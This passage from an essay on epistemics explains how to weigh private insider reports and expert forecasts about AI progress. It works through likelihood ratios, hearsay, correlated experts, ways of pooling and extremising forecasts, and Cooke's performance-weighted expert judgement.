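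Hubinger's 10% is his own estimate, and it comes with a time limit. When he says "we", he is reporting what his colleagues believe, and readers can't tell how many of them he asked. "Could kill" is also vague, because it fits a chance of 1% or of 60%. Someone who wants to quote him accurately should attribute the 10% only to him, not to Anthropic's other employees.

Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and many people read the post as either a public-relations disaster or deliberate marketing through fear. These readings assume opposite financial interests, so knowing that money is at stake doesn't show which way to correct for it. Staff have a reason to exaggerate if frightening claims attract investors by making the company look powerful. But if such claims scare investors off, staff have a reason to keep quiet, and a researcher who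 speaks up anyway is more believable.

Earlier statements are better evidence of whether the post was marketing. Axios notes that influential people in AI have said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Anthropic therefore did not need to invent Hubinger's view for its share sale. It would also be odd marketing for the company to announce that it has no plan for controlling its most important future product. This does not show that the view is correct or that most of his colleagues hold it.

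People who have left a company can speak more freely, but they aren't a random sample either. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* (2026) reports a forecast by Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, that superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away. His forecast is easier to check than an anonymous rumour because people can look up his work and ask him again in 2028. But the headline gives only the near end of his range, and "could be" doesn't specify a probability. The forecast may also be difficult to score, because NDTV notes that there is no agreed threshold for superintelligence, and Turner said that AI is already superintelligent at mathematics "in many ways".

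Someone who resigns over a danger, or feels strongly enough to discuss it on stage, is likely to be more worried about it than a colleague who stays and says nothing. The colleague may be silent because she disagrees, is busy or owns shares, and outsiders often choose whichever explanation suits them.

A survey of staff is a better check on rumours than another anecdote. Anthropic's poll of its employees gives some support to rumours that people inside the leading companies expect very fast progress, though it covers only one company. The poll also can't show what Hubinger meant by "we", because someone can expect rapid progress without expecting extinction.

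### Why listen to private reports at all?

Private reports can include information that isn't public yet. Turner mentioned that OpenAI had used internal models to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Anyone who heard about such results from an employee before OpenAI announced them would have known more about the state of AI than someone who had read every published benchmark.

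Such reports may also correct a false public impression. If the AI specialists in the digital-minds survey guessed too low because their colleagues hesitate to voice unusual opinions, a frank conversation could reveal views that conferences and papers don't. Ignoring every report without a named source would leave only what people are willing to say in public, which is also a selected sample.

An insider's observations are usually more useful to an outsider than her feelings about them. If she says "Our new model solved nine of the ten problems we gave it", outsiders can partly check the claim against the company's next release. "Everyone here is terrified" could describe a reaction to a discovery, a mood after a colleague's resignation, or the feelings of only three people. If the person repeating it can't say what frightened them, the listener has learned little about AI.

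Listeners can also keep a dated record of the private reports they hear and check them as products come out, though this only works for reports specific enough to be proved wrong. A friend whose hints about unreleased models have been right several times deserves more attention than one who has been saying since 2024 that their colleagues will soon announce something major.

### What a sound report states

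A sound report identifies who was asked and how they were chosen. It gives the exact question, including any assumption or time limit, and the number of people who were invited and who answered that question. It also gives the date, since a view of AI from two years ago may concern systems that nobody uses any more. It makes clear whether the words are the researchers' own or someone else's summary.

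The extinction claim can be reported accurately in three sentences: "In summer 2022, AI Impacts surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences, and about 17% of those invited took part. A random group of them estimated the chance that human inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Of the 162 who answered, 81 said 10% or more." This is less exciting than "half of AI researchers", but a reader can judge it without finding the survey.

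The neuroscientist could improve her own remark in the same way. She might say, "In September I asked two friends who train language models whether, by 2036, an AI system would learn a new video game from as little practice as a person needs. One put the chance at 20% and the other said he had no idea. Both think most of their colleagues would say no, but neither has asked." Her listener would then know that "the researchers I know" were two people, that only one had a forecast, and that it was about a video game.

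## How much one person's impression should move you

A listener can treat a researcher's opinion much like a medical test result. A doctor learns little from a positive test if healthy patients usually test positive too. Similarly, a listener learns little from a researcher's "no" if the researcher would probably have said no anyway. The *likelihood ratio* measures this as how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

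Suppose a listener gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI will not, within ten years, learn new skills from as few examples as a person needs. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) She then asks one of the neuroscientist's friends, who agrees with the claim. Suppose he predicts failure for 80% of the capabilities that don't arrive in time and for 20% of those that do. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

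The listener updates by multiplying odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1, or 50%. She ends up undecided, even though he is usually right, because she started by thinking the claim was probably false. Someone who started at 60% would move to 86% after hearing the same remark.

A well-known sceptic can often be right and still provide little evidence. Suppose he says "no" to 95% of the capabilities that fail to arrive and to 80% of those that do arrive. His "no" then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which raises a listener's probability that a capability will fail to arrive from 20% to only 23%. A "yes" from him is much stronger evidence, because its ratio is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which lowers her probability from 20% to 6%.

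### Hearsay and selection

The listener may hear the friend's opinion only through the neuroscientist. Suppose she passes it on correctly 70% of the time and otherwise says "yes" or "no" at random, perhaps because she has mixed up two conversations. If the claim is true, the listener hears "no" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. If it is false, the listener hears "no" with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.4 instead of 4, so the listener moves to 38% instead of 50%.

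Selective quotation can weaken the evidence more than honest mistakes can. Suppose the neuroscientist has five such friends, who form their opinions independently, and she quotes one who says "no" whenever she can. If the claim is true, at least one will almost certainly say "no". If it is false, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so the ratio is only 1.5. If she would have found someone to say "no" whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 20%, however distinguished the friend is.

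| What the listener hears | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend says "no" | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| The neuroscientist reports a "no", with some errors | 71% | 29% | 2.4 | 38% |
| She quotes a "no" if any of five friends gives one | Nearly 100% | 67% | 1.5 | 27% |
| She would have found a "no" either way | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

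The neuroscientist may add that she agrees with her friend. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) shows that such agreement adds nothing if she is just as likely to adopt her friend's opinion when it is false as when it is true. She is then a "non-discriminating reflector" of him, and her agreement has a ratio of 1, whether she adopts his opinions always or only 40% of the time. A listener who counted her as another expert with a ratio of 4 would move to 80% when he should have stayed at 50%.

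Her agreement counts for something if she reached it independently, such as through her own experiments. It also counts if she listened to his reasons, thought of objections he had missed and found that they failed.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle always holds, and he thinks its failure matters for how people should treat rumours. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow. If the neuroscientist has stopped listening to friends who were often wrong, her trust in this one is some evidence that he is reliable. But she can only have judged her friends' accuracy from forecasts that have already come due, and his ten-year forecasts are not due yet.

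### Estimating a likelihood ratio

The most direct way to estimate someone's ratio is to look at their past forecasts. Suppose the friend once gave dated opinions on 30 capabilities, of which 15 arrived in time and 15 didn't. He said "no" to 12 of those that didn't and to 3 of those that did, so his ratio is (12/15)/(3/15) = 4. The estimate is rough, because one more wrong "no" would have reduced it to 3 and one fewer would have raised it to 6. The listener's new probability would be 43% with a ratio of 3 and 60% with a ratio of 6.

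His accuracy alone would be misleading. If 24 of the 30 capabilities had not arrived, someone who said "no" to everything would have been right 80% of the time, but their ratio would have been 1.

Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. To show how a novice could check one, he uses the example of a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only someone who knows astronomy can say today whether it will happen, but anyone in the street will be able to see it on the day. He admits that novices rarely know experts' records, since a juror, for instance, can't leave the court to research the witnesses. A record is stronger evidence when lucky guesses are unlikely, as with landing a spacecraft on the Moon, than when someone could easily guess right several times, as with yes-or-no forecasts.

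Most scored forecasts about AI look only one to three years ahead. If the ratio comes from forecasts like these, the listener should move it closer to 1 for a ten-year question, though nobody knows how much closer.

Without a record, the listener can at least ask which AI systems the friend has used and when. Goldman imagines a driver sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A researcher who last tried a leading model in 2024 is like that speaker when he describes what AI can do now. He might have said the same thing whether or not this year's models could manage with fewer examples, so his remark is almost no evidence about them.

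It also helps if the friend can give reasons that someone else can check. He might say that the best system he knows of needs 500 hours of practice at a new video game to match a person who has practised for two. The listener can look for a published result or ask another researcher. If he says only that AI "doesn't really understand", she has nothing to look up. Once she has confirmed his figure, she should update on it and give his opinion less additional weight, because that opinion is probably based in large part on the figure.

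Even a true reason may not support the conclusion. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on gwern.net, attributes many overconfident denials to people who consider only one way to reach a goal and show that one of its steps is hard. There may be several ways, and developers need only one to work. The friend may be right that today's training methods need too much practice, but the listener should then ask him why no other method will need less.

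A listener who can't follow the experts' reasons at all may still learn something from their debate. Goldman considers it a fair sign of greater expertise if one expert answers every objection and the other never does. He is much more doubtful that speed and polish show expertise, since lawyers can coach a witness to have both.

The listener should also ask what the friend stands to gain. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap may be because companies pay to study their more promising drugs. But when so few company-funded reports are unfavourable, a reader learns little from another favourable one, while an unfavourable one is worth reading closely. Similarly, an employee whose shares gain value when AI advances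 quickly is more convincing when he says that a capability is far away.

An expert's stake in AI is a cue that is easy to abuse, because almost everyone who knows much about AI has one. A review in The Philosopher describes Ballantyne's warning that people who see bias in others may be showing their own. One safeguard is to decide how much a stake should count before hearing which side the expert is on.

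### What can't AI do in two years?

A listener who has to wait ten years to check a forecast can ask for a shorter-term one. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, describes trying this at a conference where, he says, most of a panel of famous AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

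The panel fell silent. Eventually two people answered, more tentatively than the panel had spoken about AGI. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other predicted that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where it had recently scored 50% to 60%.

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which the same pronoun refers to different things, and a person can easily tell which. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. A program that guesses gets about half right.

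Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about AGI didn't come from a model of future progress. He argued that anyone who can rule out an achievement for ten years should be able to rule out much easier ones for two. He thought his question had made the panelists look for such a model for the first time, and that most of them were sensible enough to see how little they could rule out.

The panelist's prediction about Winograd schemas seems to have held for the two years he was asked about and failed soon afterwards. In 2017, with about a year to go, Yudkowsky wrote that a breakthrough had already happened, citing a paper with a score of up to 70%. But the timeline in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) includes no such advance before May 2019, when a system scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. By November 2019, another had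 scored 90.1%. Anyone who took the panelist's answer as a sign that AI would struggle with these sentences for a long time was wrong.

In *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Yudkowsky that most talk about AGI makes little use of models of AI progress, but thinks Yudkowsky was unfair to the panel. Few people have such an answer ready. To find the *least* impressive impossible thing, panelists must think of many candidates, compare them and decide what "very confident" means. They also risk embarrassment if they are wrong. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the audience, and his company might have set out to achieve whatever a panelist named. So the panel's silence may have been a sign of careful thought.

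Mowshowitz also denies that a long-range forecast has to imply short-range ones. Someone may expect several more decades of machine-learning progress before AGI, or think that AGI needs a different approach, without knowing what the next two years will bring. He once watched two well-informed people discuss at length when AGI would arrive without mentioning any concrete short-term predictions. A commenter under his post compares this with climate scientists, who can forecast a long-term trend without forecasting the weather. Another replies that if no achievement, however impressive, would change someone's date for AGI, it is hard to see how anything could prove them wrong.

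The story is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Yudkowsky tells it to support his own argument, and he doesn't name the conference or say how many people were on the panel. His question is still useful, especially if the listener asks it in private, allows a day to think and asks for a probability.

An example shows how much the answers could help. Suppose the listener thinks the friend is as likely to be well informed (a ratio of 4) as to be guessing (a ratio of 1). His "no" about the next ten years then moves her from 20% to 32%. Now suppose that well-informed people get 90% of their two-year predictions right and guessers get 60%. One correct prediction would raise the chance that he is well informed to 60%, and his "no" would then move her from 20% to 35%. Five correct predictions in a row would raise that chance to 88%, and his "no" would move her from 20% to 45%. These figures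 assume that people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over ten, which Mowshowitz doubts.

A short-term prediction can also be too narrow. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote many of the Winograd schemas, that clever engineers would find tricks to solve them without making progress in understanding language. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, now say that Hofstadter was right. If the neuroscientist's friend predicts that no AI will learn one particular video game from two hours of practice by 2028, a system trained on very similar games might prove him wrong without having gained a general ability to learn from few examples. A listener can reduce this risk by asking for several predictions about quite different skills.

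### Defer, or trust your own analysis?

So far the listener has started from her own view, the 20%, and adjusted it. Writers on expertise disagree about how much that starting view should count.

Goldman considers a novice who has no opinion on the question, or no confidence in her opinion, and argues that she can still judge the experts by their arguments, their interests, their track records, and other experts' agreement with them and appraisals of them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices are badly placed to settle the question themselves, but doubts that judging the experts reliably leaves them better off. Goldman can reply that he calls his own conclusion mixed and claims only that novices sometimes have good grounds for trusting one expert over another. In AI, anyone can check a forecast of a benchmark score within a year or two, so listeners should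 have such grounds more often than jurors do.

Gregory Lewis (*In defence of epistemic modesty*, 2017) goes further and argues that even people who have a view should, in most cases, replace it with the one an idealised group of knowledgeable people would agree on. He reasons that anyone's own reading of the evidence is only one among many, and that people tend to be overconfident in theirs. This differs from following the majority because well-informed people's views count for more.

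Deference on this scale can lead people to count the same opinion several times. If the neuroscientist adopts her friend's view and then reports it as her own, a listener who talks to both will hear one opinion twice. Lewis therefore distinguishes between a person's view "by my lights" and her view "all things considered". She might say that she reads the evidence as pointing to 80%, but believes 60% because her peers disagree. She should act on the 60%, but the 80% is usually more useful to other people, who can combine it with other readings.

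A commenter under Lewis's essay describes an unpublished simulation of what happens without this distinction. People guess a cow's weight one after another, and each announces a mixture of the crowd's average so far and her own observation. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. Suppose the second person's announcement is 80% the first guess and 20% her own observation. The average of their two announcements then depends 90% on what the first person saw. The problem would disappear if everyone announced only her own observation and privately believed the average, as Lewis recommends.

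A comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty (distillation)*, a summary of Lewis's essay, raises a harder objection to his view. If experts on reasoning reject strong modesty, then a modest person should apparently reject it too. Daoust notes in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that many philosophers do think people must trust their own standards, because they consider the alternative incoherent. He defends modesty only in some social settings, such as juries, where people of limited ability work together. Lewis's best reply may be that how much to defer is one more question for experts. Whatever they answered, it would not follow that a newcomer to AI can forecast it better than people who have studied it for years.

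In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues against modesty as a general rule. He thinks people should ask whether anyone with the power to correct a mistake would gain by correcting it. An amateur should doubt that she has found an underpriced share, because thousands of professionals would profit from finding it first. But he thought an outsider could reasonably conclude that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight, because its officials had little to gain personally from a better one. He adds that people should test such conclusions against events whenever they can and be ready to change their minds in either direction.

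By Yudkowsky's standard, expert opinion on AGI deserves less respect than a share price. A professor who says "not for fifty years" will probably have retired before anyone can prove her wrong. But the listener faces no penalty for a wrong forecast either, so bad incentives are a reason to distrust the listener's opinion as well as the professor's. People can also easily think of bad incentives behind any opinion they already dislike.

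*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists some of Yudkowsky's past beliefs about technology that look overconfident, as a reason to defer to him less. Its author later explained that he had picked the examples that came to mind first, and wasn't sure they were the main beliefs behind Yudkowsky's work. A list of Yudkowsky's remembered mistakes can't give a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out the times he was right.

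Lewis and Yudkowsky both discuss when to follow a body of experts. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky argued in 2021 that no such body exists for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. A forecast draws on machine learning, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and no job or credential shows that someone is good at combining them. Karnofsky compares relying only on AI researchers to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, when they know only part of the answer.

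Karnofsky sympathises with sceptics who would ignore forecasts of transformative AI until hundreds of experts have checked each other's work and agreed. But he thinks that could take too long, and that someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to notice an important problem. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%.

The best answer to Karnofsky is that the lack of a field weakens his own forecast too. He helped run Open Philanthropy, which produced many of the reports behind that forecast. He tried to make up for the missing field by having outside specialists review the reports, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an independent check, found that credible experts had reviewed all but two and that his probabilities were reasonable in light of the reports. But each reviewer could vouch only for the part in her own discipline.

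More people now forecast AI regularly than in 2021, but those who have studied the question most still disagree. In a 2023 discussion, also called *AI Timelines*, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on it estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40. A listener who wanted to defer to a specialist would have had to choose one, and that choice could have changed her estimate by 36 years.

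## Combining many judgements

A listener who can't choose between Kokotajlo's 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40 could combine the three forecasts. A combined forecast is usually more accurate than one picked at random from the group. The improvement depends on whether the forecasters make different mistakes or the same one, and on the rule for combining their forecasts.

### Nine friends who say no

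One "no" from the neuroscientist's friend, with a likelihood ratio of 4, moved the listener from 20% to 50%. If nine such friends said "no" independently, their combined ratio would be about 262,000, leaving her almost certain. But friends who read the same papers and train the same kind of model tend to make the same mistakes. After the first few had said "no", she could have predicted the ninth answer, so it would add little evidence.

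Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. Let each judge's errors have variance σ², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of *n* judges then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*, while the average of *m* independent judges has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

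*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent judges. A tenth raises this only to 1.82, and adding more can never raise it above 1/ρ = 2.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

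As a rough guide, the listener can raise the ratio of 4 to the power of the effective number of friends rather than the actual number. Nine friends with a correlation of 0.5 then give 4^1.8, or about 12, which moves her from 20% to 75%. A thousand such friends couldn't take her past 80%. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little an extra correlated expert usually adds.

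Experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite average correlations of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff who forecast *Time* magazine's advertising, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures are probably too high to use in the formula, because they compare forecasts rather than errors, and good forecasts agree partly because they are all close to the truth. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared where the true answer fell within each expert's stated range of possibilities, which is closer to comparing errors. Across 40 panels of at least ten experts, the average correlation was 0.39. At that level, ten experts would count as 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size as at most 2.6.

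Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts' judgements correlate. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of several cues and adds some random error. The correlation between the cues matters most. An engineer who looks only at mathematics benchmarks and an economist who looks only at coding benchmarks share no evidence, but if the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, so will their forecasts, apart from random error. A low correlation isn't always a good sign, because random error from careless experts also lowers it.

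### What averaging leaves behind

In the earlier benchmark example, the outsider had a bias of 4 points and noise of 10, while the insider had a bias of 10 points and noise of 5. Averaging the judgements of several outsiders, or of several insiders, reduces only the noise, as the table shows.

| Who forecasts | Bias² | Noise² after averaging | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outsider | 16 | 100 | 116 |
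| Nine independent outsiders | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Nine outsiders with a correlation of 0.5 | 16 | 56 | 72 |
| One insider | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Nine independent insiders | 100 | 3 | 103 |

The outsider's slight advantage becomes a large one when her judgement is combined with those of other outsiders, because most of her error was noise. Adding more insiders could never bring the insiders' error below 100.

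Adding a different group helps most when its bias is in the opposite direction. If both groups of nine are independent and guess too high, an equal mixture has a bias of 7 and an expected squared error of about 52, which is worse than using the outsiders alone. If the outsiders instead guessed 4 points too low, the mixture's bias would be 3 and its error about 12.

On many AI benchmarks, all the groups have erred in the same direction. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI had already reached 94% by September 2026. Averaging the two forecasts would have given 62.5%, further from the result than the experts' forecast. About 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more, so some of them were right, but the panel's median didn't reflect their view.

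An average of forecasts can be stable and still be inaccurate. Doubling the size of the LEAP panel would make its median move less from survey to survey, but it wouldn't bring the forecast closer to the truth if the whole panel had missed the same development.

### Three forecasts and several averages

If three people give a milestone chances of 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30% and the median is 20%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the cube root of their product. The odds are 0.11, 0.25 and 1.5, so their geometric mean is about 0.35, which corresponds to a chance of about 26%.

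The rules differ much more when someone gives an extreme answer. The second column below replaces the 10% with 0.1%.

| Rule | 10%, 20%, 60% | 0.1%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 7% |

The mean changes little whether someone thinks an event is unlikely or nearly impossible. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to that difference, which helps if someone who answered 0.1% was well informed but hurts if she was careless. A single answer of 0% makes it zero. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, so the geometric mean would have been zero regardless of the other answers.

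Geometric pooling is also what statisticians call "externally Bayesian", meaning that the order of pooling and updating on shared evidence doesn't affect the result. If all three people learn of new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the pooled probability is 58% whether they update before or after someone pools their odds. With the mean, updating first gives 55% and pooling first gives 63%.

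Combining forecasts of dates or quantities takes more care. Say one expert is 90% sure that a milestone will come between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure that it will come between 2060 and 2080. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2044 to 2056, a period in which neither expects it. A better method is to average, for each year, the two experts' probabilities that the milestone will have come by then. The combined forecast then keeps both clusters of dates and the wide gap between them.

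Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used data from 33 professional studies in which experts answered questions with known answers. In 18 of the studies, the averages of the experts' ranges missed the truth so often that a statistical test rejected them at the 5% level.

Averaging best guesses can fail too, because one wild guess can dominate the average. In an example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200, but their best guesses averaged 533. Combining their full ranges of possibilities and taking the median of the result gave a figure close to 200. Across Cooke's 40 panels, the averaged best guesses were barely more accurate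 than those of a randomly chosen expert, and larger panels did not have smaller percentage errors.

### Extremising

An average of forecasts can be too close to 50% when the forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each learns a different, independent fact with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each then forecasts 80%, so the average is also 80%. Someone who knew all three facts would have odds of 4³ = 64 to 1, or about 98%.

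*Extremising* corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%:

new odds = (pooled odds)^*a*, with *a* greater than 1.

Here *a* = 3 gives the 98%. If all three forecasters had learned the same fact, 80% would be right and *a* should be 1. Between these extremes, the effective number of judges is a reasonable guide to *a*. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 judges, which gives odds of 8, or 89%.

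Extremising away from 50% moves the combined forecast in the right direction only if the forecasters started at 50%. If they had started at 10%, learning one of the three facts would have taken each of them to 31%. Someone who knew all three would say 88%, but extremising with *a* = 3 would turn 31% into 8%. Many AI questions are like this, because forecasters start out thinking that a new capability is unlikely to arrive by any particular year.

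Extremising also makes a shared underestimate worse. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave an 8.6% chance of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. With *a* = 2, this would have become 0.9%, and the Brier score, where lower is better, would have risen from 0.84 to 0.98. Extremising helps when a group's past forecasts were on the correct side of 50% but not confident enough. Showing that a group has this pattern takes many resolved questions that didn't all depend on the same surprise.

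A reader who thinks that AI forecasts tend to be too low should raise the odds instead of extremising them. For example, doubling the odds turns the earlier 26% into 41%. But economists and machine-learning experts both overestimated how much AI would help the programmers in METR's trial, so the same correction would have made their forecasts less accurate.

### Weighting people by their answers to test questions

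The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, the best-known way to give more weight to better judges. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their own field, often about ten. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organisers do or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value.

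The organisers then score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose ranges miss the truth on two of ten questions may still be well calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated person would miss at least two 26% of the time. Such a person would miss at least seven only about once in 110,000 tries. The full score also depends on how often the truth falls above or below the expert's median. Informativeness is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that anyone below a cut-off for statistical accuracy gets no weight.

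Many experts do poorly on such tests. In the same 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke scored them on the same test questions that had set the weights, but that is an easy test to pass. They could rarely score the weights on the questions of interest, because the true answers to those rarely become known soon. So they also set the weights with 80% of the test questions, scored the combination on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

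Cooke and two colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them. The weighted combinations gave narrower ranges but had slightly lower statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Most of the improvement in best guesses came from combining experts' full ranges instead of following the usual practice of averaging their medians. Averaging medians produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as combining the ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. An organiser can therefore get much of the benefit without any test questions by asking each expert for a range and combining the ranges with equal weights.

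### Objections to Cooke's weights

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to help much, because it is hard to construct a valid measure of expertise. Cooke (2015) objected, in a reply with the same title, that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts had performed.

Early checks on those data gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke describe one by Robert Clemen in which performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other researchers found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies, then no significant advantage in a set of 40. These checks removed one test question at a time, set the weights with the rest and predicted the missing answer.

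Cooke thinks this procedure is biased against his method. For example, suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is a correct 50%. Without one of the tails, the first expert deserves four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives tails a 32% chance, so it does badly on the missing toss. Likewise, removing a head makes the combined forecast give heads a 32% chance.

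This is a fair criticism of those checks, although Cooke invented the model and helped write both of the larger evaluations that favour it. A team without him had also found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 earlier studies. Cooke and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on splitting the questions. They randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel. This shuffling should change little if nobody is consistently better than anyone else. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than chance would explain, so some experts are consistently better than others, at least within one set of questions on one subject.

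A more practical objection is that weights have to be estimated from data. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that estimating experts' skill and correlation introduces its own errors, which may explain why simple averages do so well. Weighting also works best when a panel includes at least one very good expert, and it can't make up for the absence of one.

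### What would test an AI forecaster?

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which could supply test questions. A panel might estimate what length of task next spring's best model will complete half the time, what a leading company will earn next quarter, or how much time an AI tool will save in a trial already under way. Sarma and colleagues also recommend benchmarks that add new problems every month, which would steadily supply questions whose answers nobody could have looked up.

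Some of the questions should be about learning from few examples, so that the organisers can weigh the opinions of the neuroscientist's friends. The organisers could pick ten video games that no AI system has trained on and ask how many hours of practice the best system will need to match a beginner who has played for two hours.

The questions shouldn't all depend on one event. Benchmark scores can all rise for the same reason, as they did after the 2022 tournament, and optimists would then get most of the weight. This was less of a danger in Cooke's 40 panels, because an expert who guessed lower than her colleagues on one question was hardly more likely to do so on another (the average correlation was 0.06). But someone who is optimistic about language models is probably optimistic about all the benchmarks. Adding questions about robots, company adoption and trials where AI might disappoint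 would make it harder to earn a high weight through optimism alone.

As with any short track record, weights set this way would be more believable for a forecast of 2028 than for one of 2036.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Cooke's model uses questions with known answers to identify good judges. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that can work with a single question and no track record. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The method selects the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted.

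Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles, but many people think the opposite because Los Angeles is near the Pacific and Reno is inland. In a hypothetical group, 65% make this mistake and predict that 90% will agree with them. The other 35% know that the mistake is common, and predict that 75% will make it. On average, the group predicts that 85% will choose Los Angeles and 15% will choose Reno. Reno actually gets 35%, so it is surprisingly popular and wins, even though most people chose Los Angeles.

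MIT News reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence, across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. *In crowd wisdom, the 'surprisingly popular' answer can trump ignorance* (2017) reports that Aurélien Baillon, an economist not involved in the research, praised its combination of theory and evidence.

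The method relies on some people knowing the answer and also knowing that others don't. This could be true of a few AI questions. An employee who has seen an unreleased model pass a test would say that a model can pass it, and predict that most outsiders will say none can. But nobody yet knows whether AI will learn from few examples by 2036, so there may be no informed minority to find.

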